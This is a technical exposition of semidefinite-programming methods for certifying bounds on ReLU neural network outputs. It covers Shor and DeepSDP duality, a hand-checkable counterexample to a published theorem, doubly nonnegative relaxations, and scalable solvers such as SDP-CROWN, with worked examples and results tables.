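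In the Shor relaxation, let sₖ be the vector for wₖ·x. The two neurons in pair k can have outputs of at most ½(sₖ·e + |sₖ|) and ½(−sₖ·e + |sₖ|), which add up to |sₖ|. The relaxation therefore maximises |s₁| + |s₂| + |s₃|. The matrices wₖwₖᵀ add up to 3/2 times the identity, so

> |s₁|² + |s₂|² + |s₃|² = (3/2)(E[x₁²] + E[x₂²]) ≤ 3/2.

Three numbers whose squares add up to 3/2 have a sum of at most √(3 · 3/2) = 3/√2, or about 2.121. The sum reaches this value only when all three numbers equal 1/√2.

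A matrix G that reaches it is easy to describe as an average. Let x be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), each with weight ¼, and give every neuron the output

> yᵢ = ½zᵢ + ¼√2

in place of max(0, zᵢ). Take G to be the average of vvᵀ over these four vectors v = (1, x, y). The average of each zᵢ is 0 and the average of each zᵢ² is ½, so the average of yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) = ¼zᵢ² − ⅛ is zero, as the lifted ReLU equation requires. Every neuron has an average output of ¼√2, which satisfies the linear constraints, and the six outputs add up to 3/√2.

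DeepSDP certifies the same number. With μ = ¾√2 on the disc constraint, λᵢ = √2 and νᵢ = ηᵢ = 0 for all six neurons, the proof is

> 3/√2 − f(x) = ¾√2(1 − ‖x‖²) + √2 Σᵢ yᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) + √2 Σᵢ (yᵢ − ½zᵢ − ¼√2)².

So the duality gap is zero and the relaxation gap is about 0.121.

The usual additions don't reduce this gap, because G already satisfies them:

- Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1 on the disc, so the quadratic activation bound is E[yᵢ²] ≤ yᵢ. In G, E[yᵢ²] is ¼ and yᵢ is about 0.354.
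- The upper edge of the triangle around each ReLU requires yᵢ ≤ ½(zᵢ + 1). In G, the right-hand side is ½.
- A repeated-nonlinearity constraint has the form yᵢmⱼ + yⱼmᵢ ≥ 0, where mᵢ = yᵢ − zᵢ. In this network, mᵢ is the output of the neuron with the opposite weights. The average product of two neurons' outputs in G is ⅛(1 + cos φ), where φ is the angle between their weights, so it is never negative.

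If a network f is a sum of terms |w·x|, with any number of vectors w, and the input set is a ball centred at zero, then the Shor bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 times the true maximum. To prove this, scale the ball to radius 1, let T be the true maximum, and let P be the matrix of second moments of the inputs in an optimal G. The Shor bound is then the sum of the terms √(wᵀPw). Draw a random input g from the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance P. The average of |w·g| is √(2/π) times √(wᵀPw), so the average of f(g) is √(2/π) times the Shor bound. That average is also at most T, because f(g) is at most T‖g‖ and the average length of g is at most 1. Dividing by √(2/π) gives the result. There is no such limit for a single neuron on an interval far from centred at zero.

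### A published theorem that conflicts with the example

The six-neuron network is a counterexample to a theorem in the April 2025 preprint by Azuma and colleagues. According to the theorem, the Shor relaxation has a rank-one optimal solution whenever the network has one hidden layer and the input set is a ball. In the example, every feasible rank-one matrix corresponds to evaluating the network on an input and has a value of at most 2. The matrix G above is also feasible and has a value of 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, so no optimal solution can have rank one.

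The theorem's other assumptions don't explain the conflict. As printed, they can never hold at the same time. The intended condition was probably that DeepSDP has a bounded set of optimal solutions, and the six-neuron network meets it. The disc has an interior and every neuron has nonzero weights, so the Shor relaxation has a Slater point, which guarantees that the set is bounded.

The mistake appears to be in the two lemmas before the theorem. They change the vectors that represent a solution but keep the coefficients m and M fixed, even though both depend on those vectors. The example shows why this kind of step is unsafe. In the optimal G, the three vectors sₖ each have length 1/√2. Replacing the input vectors with multiples of e changes these lengths to 1, ½ and ½ for the input w₁, which reduces their sum from 2.121 to 2.

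Limiting the theorem to balls centred at zero and neurons without biases would not remove the conflict, since the example has both properties. For balls centred elsewhere, the neuron on [−4, ½] is a simpler example of the conflict, because an interval is a one-dimensional ball and the gap there is about 0.223.

Azuma and colleagues do not appear to have released a corrected version. A later paper, *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, credits them with tight relaxations for single-neuron networks and for the "edgeless" case, in which no two neurons of undetermined state share an input. Its summary of their results leaves out the ball. This omission is only weak evidence that others doubt the theorem, but the counterexample can be checked by hand, so a verifier shouldn't rely on the theorem. The counterexample does not affect the single-neuron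 result or the result for diagonal weights.

### Dividing the problem

One way to reduce the gap is to split the input set into parts, bound the output on each part, and keep the largest bound. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies how to do this for linear and semidefinite relaxations.

For the neuron on [−4, ½], splitting the interval once at zero is enough to make the bound exact. On [−4, 0] the formula gives 16/32 = ½, and on [0, ½] the neuron is always active and the bound is also ½. The overall bound is therefore ½, the true maximum on [−4, ½], even though the bound on [−4, 0] uses only the global ReLU constraints and the true maximum there is 0.

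For the six-neuron network, we can cut the disc into six equal sectors, each centred on the weight vector of one neuron. No neuron changes state within a sector. If we add the linear equations y = z for the active neurons and y = 0 for the others, the objective becomes 2w·x, where w is the weight vector at the centre of the sector. The disc constraint limits w·x to 1, so all six bounds are exactly 2. In larger networks, fixing every neuron's state can require dividing the input set into exponentially many parts.

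Ma and Sojoudi divide the problem in a different way. They point out that the lifted matrix of a real run satisfies E[t²] ≤ t² for every weighted sum t of the network's values, where the right-hand side is the square of the average. The Shor relaxation guarantees only the reverse inequality. The missing condition isn't convex, so they replace it with straight lines. If t is known to lie between p and q, they cut this range into pieces and note that on the piece from a to b,

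> E[t²] ≤ (a + b)t − ab.

This is the quadratic box constraint for a shorter interval, and it limits the variance of t to ¼(b − a)². Every real run satisfies the constraint for at least one piece. Ma and Sojoudi use this either-or statement to derive new linear constraints on G that exclude the current solution, then solve the relaxation again and repeat. They choose t from the directions in which the current solution is furthest from rank one. They also prove that, for a given number of pieces, pieces of equal length give the closest approximation.

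They argue that ordinary convex constraints are less useful, and that multiplying the linear ReLU inequalities together adds computation without reducing the gap. But their proof covers only the product of each inequality y − z ≥ 0 with itself. This product is a square, so it is nonnegative in any positive semidefinite G. Products that involve two different neurons can help, as the repeated-nonlinearity constraint did in the earlier two-neuron example.

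### Nonnegative products

Brown and colleagues extend the use of products of this kind as far as possible. They describe the network entirely through nonnegative quantities. For each neuron, these are the output yᵢ and the size mᵢ of the negative part of zᵢ. For an input polytope Hx ≤ h, the slacks hⱼ − Hⱼ·x are nonnegative on every allowed input, and the inputs can be split into positive and negative parts.

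Let G now be the lifted matrix for the constant 1 and all these quantities. The program includes every linear equation between them, such as yᵢ − mᵢ = zᵢ, in both its original and squared forms. Together, the two forms force the difference between the two sides to have zero variance, so the equation holds between the vectors and not only on average. The Shor relaxation used so far enforces this automatically, because zᵢ is only shorthand for a combination of the other entries.

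The last requirement is that G be completely positive, meaning that G = KKᵀ for a matrix K with no negative entries. This makes the program exact for a bounded polytope. The ReLU equation makes the products yᵢmᵢ sum to zero over the columns of K. None of these products is negative, so each one is zero. If a column's entry for the constant 1 is positive, dividing the column by that entry therefore gives a vector that satisfies every constraint of the network, which is a real run on an allowed input. If that entry is 0, the whole column is zero because the polytope is bounded. G is then an average of real runs, so its objective value can't exceed the true maximum.

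The resulting program is convex and has no relaxation gap, but it is no easier to solve than the original problem. The difficulty is now in the condition on K, since even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. In the dual, vᵀMv ≥ 0 has to hold only for vectors v without negative entries, rather than for every v as in DeepSDP. Matrices M with this property are called copositive, and recognising them is also hard.

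A practical compromise is to require only that G be doubly nonnegative, meaning positive semidefinite with nonnegative entries. This condition is equivalent to complete positivity for matrices with up to four rows and weaker for larger ones. The result is still a semidefinite program.

For a single neuron, one of these conditions removes the whole gap. The product of the output y and the slack u − x is nonnegative, so E[xy] ≤ uy. The ReLU equation makes E[xy] equal to E[y²], which is at least y², and it follows that y ≤ u. For the neuron on [−4, ½], DeepSDP's proof is

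> ½ − y = 2y(½ − x) + 2y(x − y) + 2(y − ½)².

For the six-neuron network on the disc, requiring nonnegative products between all the neurons leaves the bound at 3/√2, because the optimal G already meets this requirement. Replacing the disc with a polytope doesn't make the bound exact either. On the hexagon |wₖ·x| ≤ 1 for k = 1, 2 and 3, the true maximum is still 2, because the output is twice the largest |wₖ·x|.

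We represent the two inputs by unit vectors perpendicular to each other and to e. Each of the six pre-activations then has a unit vector s perpendicular to e. We represent the neuron's output by ½(e + s), its negative part by ½(e − s) and the slack in the matching side of the hexagon by e − s. An input with vector p has positive part ½(e + p) and negative part ½(e − p). The vectors for the outputs, the slacks and the positive and negative parts all make an angle of 45 degrees with e, so no two of them are more than 90 degrees apart and every entry of the lifted matrix is nonnegative. The vectors ½(e + s) and ½(e − s) are perpendicular, as the ReLU equation requires. Each neuron has an output of ½, so the six outputs add up to 3.

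The doubly nonnegative bound is therefore at least 3, while the true value is 2. The bound is exactly 3 because the product of the slacks in two opposite sides limits each |sₖ| to 1. Tighter programs exist between the doubly nonnegative and the completely positive one. Brown and colleagues point to a sequence of cones by Pablo Parrilo that approximates the completely positive matrices increasingly closely, but the semidefinite programs grow quickly with each step.

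In tests on small random networks, the doubly nonnegative relaxation performs much better than in this example. Brown and colleagues generated 100 networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, and compared each relaxation's bound with the exact minimum over a square. The doubly nonnegative bound was often exact, and its median error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of the other relaxations. The original DeepSDP constraints and the layer-based relaxation of Batten and colleagues were exact on some of the networks, but the 2018 relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues was not exact on any.

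They also removed one group of constraints at a time from the doubly nonnegative program. Without the constraints that keep the matrix entries nonnegative, the relative error was between 243 and 51,000. These numbers probably reflect where the solver stopped, not the real bounds. The removed constraints include those on the products of opposite slacks, and without those nothing limits the squares of the inputs. As in the earlier example with linear input constraints, the bound is then infinite as soon as one neuron's output can push the objective in the wrong direction. The experiment confirms that some of the product constraints are necessary, but doesn't show how much the others contribute.

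In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (August 2026) tested the doubly nonnegative relaxation on another 100 ReLU networks. Their values were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite relaxation and matched the exact answer from mixed-integer programming in 95% of cases. To save time, they searched only among matrices G of rank at most two. Such a search can stop at a local optimum below the relaxation's true value, and that local optimum is not a valid bound on the network. This happened in some of their results, so the 95% measures how often the method found the exact answer, without necessarily proving it.

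## What each side of the duality offers a solver

Even when the two bounds are equal, the choice of program matters because solvers often stop before they reach the optimum, especially on large networks. Any feasible multipliers in DeepSDP give a valid bound, however far they are from optimal. A feasible but suboptimal G in the Shor relaxation cannot certify safety, because its value can lie below the true maximum.

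For example, the earlier network with y₁ = max(0, 2x) and y₂ = max(0, 3y₁) has a maximum of 6, and the first multipliers we found certified an upper bound of 22. That bound is loose but correct, so it would verify any requirement with a limit of 22 or more. A feasible G with the value 3 gives no upper bound.

An unfinished G can still suggest a counterexample, since its first row contains an input. If G is close to rank one, the network's output at that input should be close to the value of G, but the verifier has to run the network to check. Take f(x) = max(0, x) − ¾max(0, x + 1) on [−1, 3], whose maximum of 0 occurs at both ends. The average of the two endpoints' matrices has the value 0 and x = 1 in its first row, but f(1) = −½. The eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue gives a better input here. Scaled so that its first entry is 1, it has x ≈ 3.26, and clipping this to the interval gives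 x = 3, where f is 0.

Verifiers usually look for counterexamples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that raises c·f(x) and returns it to the input set whenever it leaves. Papers on image classifiers therefore report both verified accuracy and PGD accuracy. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. PGD accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which PGD finds no counterexample, so it is an upper bound on verified accuracy.

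### A bound from any multipliers

Because of rounding, the slack matrix M that a solver returns often has a slightly negative eigenvalue. The multipliers are then not feasible, but a known limit on the size of v repairs them. Suppose ‖v‖² ≤ R² for every run on an allowed input, and the smallest eigenvalue of M is −σ with σ ≥ 0. Then

> c·f(x) ≤ d − vᵀMv ≤ d + σ‖v‖² ≤ d + σR².

This holds for any d and any multipliers with the right signs. Chiu and Zhang use the bound in this form.

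For f(x) = max(0, x) on [−1, 1], suppose a solver returns γ = ½ and λ = 1 with d = 0.99. The claim y ≤ 0.99 is false because f(1) = 1. The slack matrix has rows (0.49, 0, −½), (0, ½, −½) and (−½, −½, 1), and its smallest eigenvalue is about −0.00337. Since 1 + x² + y² ≤ 3, we can take R² = 3. The repaired bound is 0.99 + 3 × 0.00337 ≈ 1.0001, which is valid and very close to the true maximum of 1.

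Dathathri and colleagues make this repair the basis of their solver. With their rescaling to [−1, 1], described earlier, every diagonal entry of G is at most 1, and each of these limits gets its own multiplier κᵢ ≥ 0. Let r be the constant term of the Lagrangian, and let M₀ be the slack matrix with d = r, which has a zero in its top-left corner. If −σ is the smallest eigenvalue of M₀ + diag(κ), or σ = 0 when that matrix has no negative eigenvalue, then

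> c·f(x) ≤ r + Σᵢ (κᵢ + σ).

The reason is that raising every κᵢ by σ makes the matrix positive semidefinite, and each vᵢ² is at most 1. The LMI has become a penalty in the objective, and the only constraints left are the signs of the multipliers. (Their κ is twice the one here, with a factor of ½ in front of the sum. The pseudocode in the paper omits the ½, so the bound it returns is valid but looser than necessary.)

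The same neuron shows how the penalty works. With every multiplier at zero, M₀ has rows (0, 0, −½), (0, 0, 0) and (−½, 0, 0). Its smallest eigenvalue is −½, so the bound is 3 × ½ = 1.5. The eigenvector is w = (1, 0, 1)/√2, which pairs x = 0 with y = 1. A network can't do this, and the matrix 3wwᵀ violates the lifted ReLU equation: its entry for xy is 0 and its entry for y² is 3/2. The difference of −3/2 is also the rate at which the bound changes as λ rises from zero. The bound for each λ is

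> (3/2)(√(1 + 2λ²) − λ),

which falls to about 1.06 at λ = 1/√2. Using κ instead, with ½ on the entries for 1 and y, gives exactly 1. Dathathri and colleagues start from a point of this second kind, with all the ReLU multipliers at zero. For a linear objective, the starting bound is what the activation bounds give on their own, and the solver improves it from there.

At each step, the solver approximates one eigenvector with the Lanczos algorithm, which multiplies the matrix by a series of vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the network. The solver never stores the matrix, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons. An interior-point solver needs memory proportional to the fourth power of that number, which Dathathri and colleagues estimate at about 10 petabytes for 10,000 neurons.

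Lanczos can overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, because its estimate comes from a trial vector and no trial vector can give a value below the true minimum. The penalty may then be too small to give a valid bound, so Dathathri and colleagues compute the final bound with a full eigendecomposition. This takes about five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step.

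### What the dual method achieved in 2020

Dathathri and colleagues tested the solver on networks that were not trained to be easy to verify. CNN-A has about 10,000 neurons and 200,000 parameters, CNN-B has about 20,000 neurons and 2 million parameters, and the fully connected network has about 1,000 neurons. All three were trained on data that included images altered to fool them.

| Network | Largest pixel change | Linear relaxation | Dual method | PGD ceiling |
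|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.1 | 26.6% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| CNN-A, MNIST | 0.1 | 0.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| CNN-A, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.8% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2.2% | 32.8% | 64.0% |

These gains were large for their time, but on one GPU an image took up to 15 minutes for the fully connected networks and up to three hours for the convolutional ones.

An earlier interior-point solution of the Shor relaxation had certified 82% on the fully connected network. By weak duality, switching to the dual can't explain the rise to 91%, most of which came from better activation bounds. On ten images with matching constraints, the interior-point bound was on average 0.80 above the best value PGD found, and the dual method's bound was another 0.10 higher. So the relaxation gap was probably a much larger source of error than stopping the dual method early.

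On CNN-B, verified accuracy is 31 percentage points below the upper bound given by PGD attacks, and Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap was wider in preliminary tests on larger networks.

The method also handles quadratic objectives. Dathathri and colleagues bounded the squared error of a decoder, a network that rebuilds an image from a short code. They certified half of the test images against changes to the code about 50 times as large as those interval arithmetic could handle.

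### Multipliers that are functions

Berrada and colleagues reach the same dual from a different starting point. They choose a function φₖ of each hidden layer's values. For a network with fixed weights, the output is then a sum in which each φₖ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

> c·f(x) = φ₁(x¹) + [φ₂(x²) − φ₁(x¹)] + … + [c·f(x) − φ_L(xᴸ)].

Each term depends only on one layer's values, because those values determine the next layer's. Maximising each term separately over the box of values its layer can take cannot lower the total, so the sum of the maxima is an upper bound for any choice of functions.

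If φₖ(xᵏ) is the final output that the rest of the network produces from xᵏ, every bracket is zero and the bound is exact, but maximising the first term is then the original problem. Simpler functions give easier problems and looser bounds. Linear functions give the dual of the standard linear relaxation.

Suppose instead that each φₖ is quadratic, with φ_L linear, and that a two-layer Shor relaxation bounds each separate maximum. Berrada and colleagues prove that the best total of these bounds equals the dual optimum of Raghunathan and colleagues' relaxation. This follows from the layer-by-layer split of the lifted matrix described earlier. The multipliers on the products that neighbouring matrices share are the quadratic coefficients of φₖ, and the multipliers on the shared values are its linear coefficients.

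For the network with y₁ = max(0, 2x) and y₂ = max(0, 3y₁), the function φ₁(y₁) = ¾y₁² gives a bound of 6, which is the exact maximum. The first term, ¾y₁², is at most ¾ · 2² = 3 over the inputs. The second term, 3y₁ − ¾y₁², is also at most 3, at y₁ = 2. The coefficient ¾ is the share of the diagonal entry for y₁² that the earlier split of this network's proof gave to the second block.

Berrada and colleagues used linear functions, or a linear function plus an exponential, in their experiments, so their results show the value of the framework for networks with random weights or inputs but don't test the semidefinite dual.

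### Searching the primal with few columns

A solver can also replace the matrix G with a smaller one. Any positive semidefinite G of rank at most r equals UUᵀ for a matrix U with r columns. Chiu and Zhang search over U, so the semidefinite condition holds automatically. For a network with 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons, G has 985 rows and about 486,000 distinct entries, while a U with ten columns has 9,850 entries. However, the problem in U is nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum.

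The dual tells the solver whether it has. A local solver returns U together with Lagrange multipliers. At a stationary point, the derivative of the Lagrangian d − ⟨M, UUᵀ⟩ with respect to U is zero, which means that

> MU = 0.

So MG = 0, as in complementary slackness, and the multipliers of slack inequalities are zero, which gives ⟨C, G⟩ = d. The only remaining condition is that M be positive semidefinite, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue is nonnegative. If it is, the multipliers are feasible for DeepSDP and their bound equals the value of G, so the multipliers and G are both optimal. One eigenvalue calculation can therefore confirm that a local search has found the global optimum of the Shor relaxation.

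If the smallest eigenvalue is −σ < 0, the repaired bound d + σR² is still valid. Adding a new column t·w to U, where w is the corresponding unit eigenvector, raises the Lagrangian by σt². Chiu and Zhang prove that, under a condition on the neurons, small corrections restore the constraints and keep this gain, so the solver restarts with the extra column. Guaranteeing that this process reaches the optimum can require a number of columns proportional to the square root of the matrix size, but in their experiments ten were enough to reduce the duality gap to 10⁻⁸.

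Chiu and Zhang tested three MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on a laptop, using 1,000 correctly classified images and a ball as the input set. The table gives the number of images certified and the average time per image for two of the networks.

| Method | Trained on altered images, radius 1.0 | Ordinary training, radius 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD ceiling | 774 | 485 |
| Low-rank, with activation bounds | 762 (47 s) | 381 (156 s) |
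| Low-rank, without activation bounds | 757 (28 s) | 187 (30 s) |
| α,β-CROWN | 672 (24 s) | 124 (253 s) |
| Best linear relaxation | 209 (8 s) | 37 (19 s) |

α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, and had a limit of 300 seconds. On the network with ordinary training, activation bounds doubled the number of certified images, so solving the basic relaxation to optimality was not enough.

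### When the multipliers are not unique

Chiu and Zhang prove that the multipliers at a stationary point are unique if each neuron's pre-activation vector s has nonzero components both along e and perpendicular to e. This condition fails when G has rank one, the ideal case where the relaxation returns a real run of the network, because every vector is then a multiple of e.

When the multipliers are not unique, a solver can return a loose bound even though an exact one is available. For y = max(0, x) on [−1, 1], the optimal G has all nine entries equal to 1. The conditions MG = 0 and complementary slackness require d = 1, γ = ½ and η = 0, but they leave ν free, with λ = 1 + ν. The vector (1, −1, 0) is an eigenvector of the slack matrix with eigenvalue ½(1 − ν). Any ν between 0 and 1 proves y ≤ 1. If the solver returns ν = 2, the eigenvalue is −½ and the repaired bound is 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5, even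 though G is optimal.

The doubly nonnegative relaxation makes this harder because it includes squared linear equations of the form aᵀGa = 0. With G = UUᵀ, the left side is the squared length of Uᵀa, and its derivative with respect to U, 2aaᵀU, is zero at every feasible U. Stationarity therefore does not constrain the equation's multiplier, although a large one may be needed to make M positive semidefinite.

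Zhang, Papalia and colleagues face this difficulty in their low-rank search of the doubly nonnegative relaxation. A tight relaxation and an optimal G are not enough for a proof, because the verifier must also choose a set of multipliers that fits G and passes the eigenvalue test. Finding the best set is another convex problem with a semidefinite condition, so it brings back part of the computation that the low-rank search avoided.

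### A small dual for each layer

Both approaches so far treat the network as a whole. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies duality to one layer at a time within linear bound propagation, which scales to much larger networks. Linear bound propagation replaces each layer's ReLUs with a linear upper bound and passes the bound back towards the input. It is fast, but it treats the neurons in a layer separately. If the layer's pre-activations lie in an n-dimensional ball, it has to enclose the ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

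SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear bound and improves its constant term. Let z be a layer's pre-activations, with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ, and let c and g be any vectors. The aim is to find a small h for which

> c·max(0, z) ≤ g·z + h throughout the ball.

Chiu and colleagues write a semidefinite relaxation of this problem and take its dual. All the multipliers except μ > 0, on the ball constraint, can be eliminated by hand. Converted to upper bounds, the result is

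> h = μ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + (1/(4μ)) Σᵢ tᵢ², where tᵢ = max(0, cᵢ − gᵢ + 2μẑᵢ, gᵢ − 2μẑᵢ).

The term μ(ρ² − ‖z − ẑ‖²) is nonnegative on the ball. Adding it to c·max(0, z) − g·z gives a sum that splits into one maximization problem per neuron, and the maximum for neuron i is tᵢ²/(4μ). Every positive μ gives a valid h, so the verifier can adjust μ by gradient steps and stop at any time. The method adds one parameter per layer, whereas a lifted matrix for a layer of n neurons has about n² entries.

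For max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂) on the unit disc, the slopes g = (½, ½) give t₁ = t₂ = ½, and the best μ gives h = 1/√2. The linear bound ½(z₁ + z₂) + 1/√2 has a maximum of √2 on the disc, which is also the function's true maximum. Bound propagation uses the same slopes with h = 1, and its maximum is about 1.71. Chiu and colleagues prove that, for a ball centred at zero, their h is the best possible for the given slopes and is smaller than the box's h by a factor of at most √n.

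The tests used 200 images per network. The table gives verified accuracy and average time per image, except that the times for the Lipschitz bound are totals. This bound multiplies the layers' spectral norms to limit how fast the output can change.

| Network and radius | PGD ceiling | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Lipschitz bound | Low-rank Shor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 29% (0.02 s) | 53% (0.3 h) |
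| ConvSmall, CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 52.5% | 43.5% (9 s) | 6% (4.4 s) | 33% (0.2 s) | too slow |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) | too slow |

ConvLarge has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, making it much larger than the networks in the 2020 tests. Chiu and colleagues describe SDP-CROWN's tightness as close to that of full semidefinite methods, but their results on the only network where they could run both don't support this. On that network, the low-rank method almost reached the upper bound on the share of images that could be certified, and SDP-CROWN certified 20 percentage points fewer. Chiu and colleagues had also retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz bounds, which suits a method that passes balls from layer to layer.

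### Diagonal dominance in place of the LMI

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why SDP-CROWN is weaker on other networks. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted, and SDP-CROWN encloses that ellipsoid in one aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, let z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂ with x in the unit disc. The possible values of z form a thin ellipse along the diagonal, with half-widths √2 and 0.1√2. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipse in a circle of radius √2, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction.

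Their new method keeps the equation z = Wx + b, with x in the region already computed for the previous layer, and optimises the slopes of the linear bound as well as its constant term. Proving that a linear bound holds over this region requires a large, dense matrix to be positive semidefinite. They replace that condition with scaled diagonal dominance, which asks for positive numbers sᵢ such that

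> Aᵢᵢsᵢ ≥ Σ_{j≠i} |Aᵢⱼ|sⱼ for every row i of the matrix A.

This condition implies that A is positive semidefinite. Since 2|tᵢtⱼ| ≤ (sⱼ/sᵢ)tᵢ² + (sᵢ/sⱼ)tⱼ² for any numbers tᵢ and tⱼ, the diagonal terms of tᵀAt add up to at least the total absolute value of the other terms. Checking the condition requires only sums along the rows, which suits a GPU, and no eigenvalues. Any bound certified this way is valid, but some positive semidefinite matrices fail the test, so the bound may be looser than one from the full semidefinite constraint.

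How much looser depends on the coordinates. For max(0, x) on [−1, 1], the slack matrix that proves y ≤ 1 is already diagonally dominant, and nothing is lost. For the same neuron on [−1, 0], the LMI certifies ⅛. Under scaled diagonal dominance, the best bound is 1, because the test ignores the signs of the off-diagonal entries and so can't distinguish this interval from [0, 1]. If we measure x from the centre of its interval, with x = −½ + ½t, the proof of ⅛ becomes

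> ⅛ − y = ⅛(1 − t²) + 2y(x − y) + 2(y − ¼t)².

Its slack matrix now passes the test with scales 4 for t and 1 for y, so the bound is ⅛ again.

On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without Lipschitz regularisation, Chiu and colleagues report that the new method improves verified accuracy over earlier methods by 17% to 57.5%, or by 27% to 63.5% with branch-and-bound. On these networks, the better description of each layer's region and the freer slopes evidently raised verified accuracy more than the stricter matrix test lowered it.
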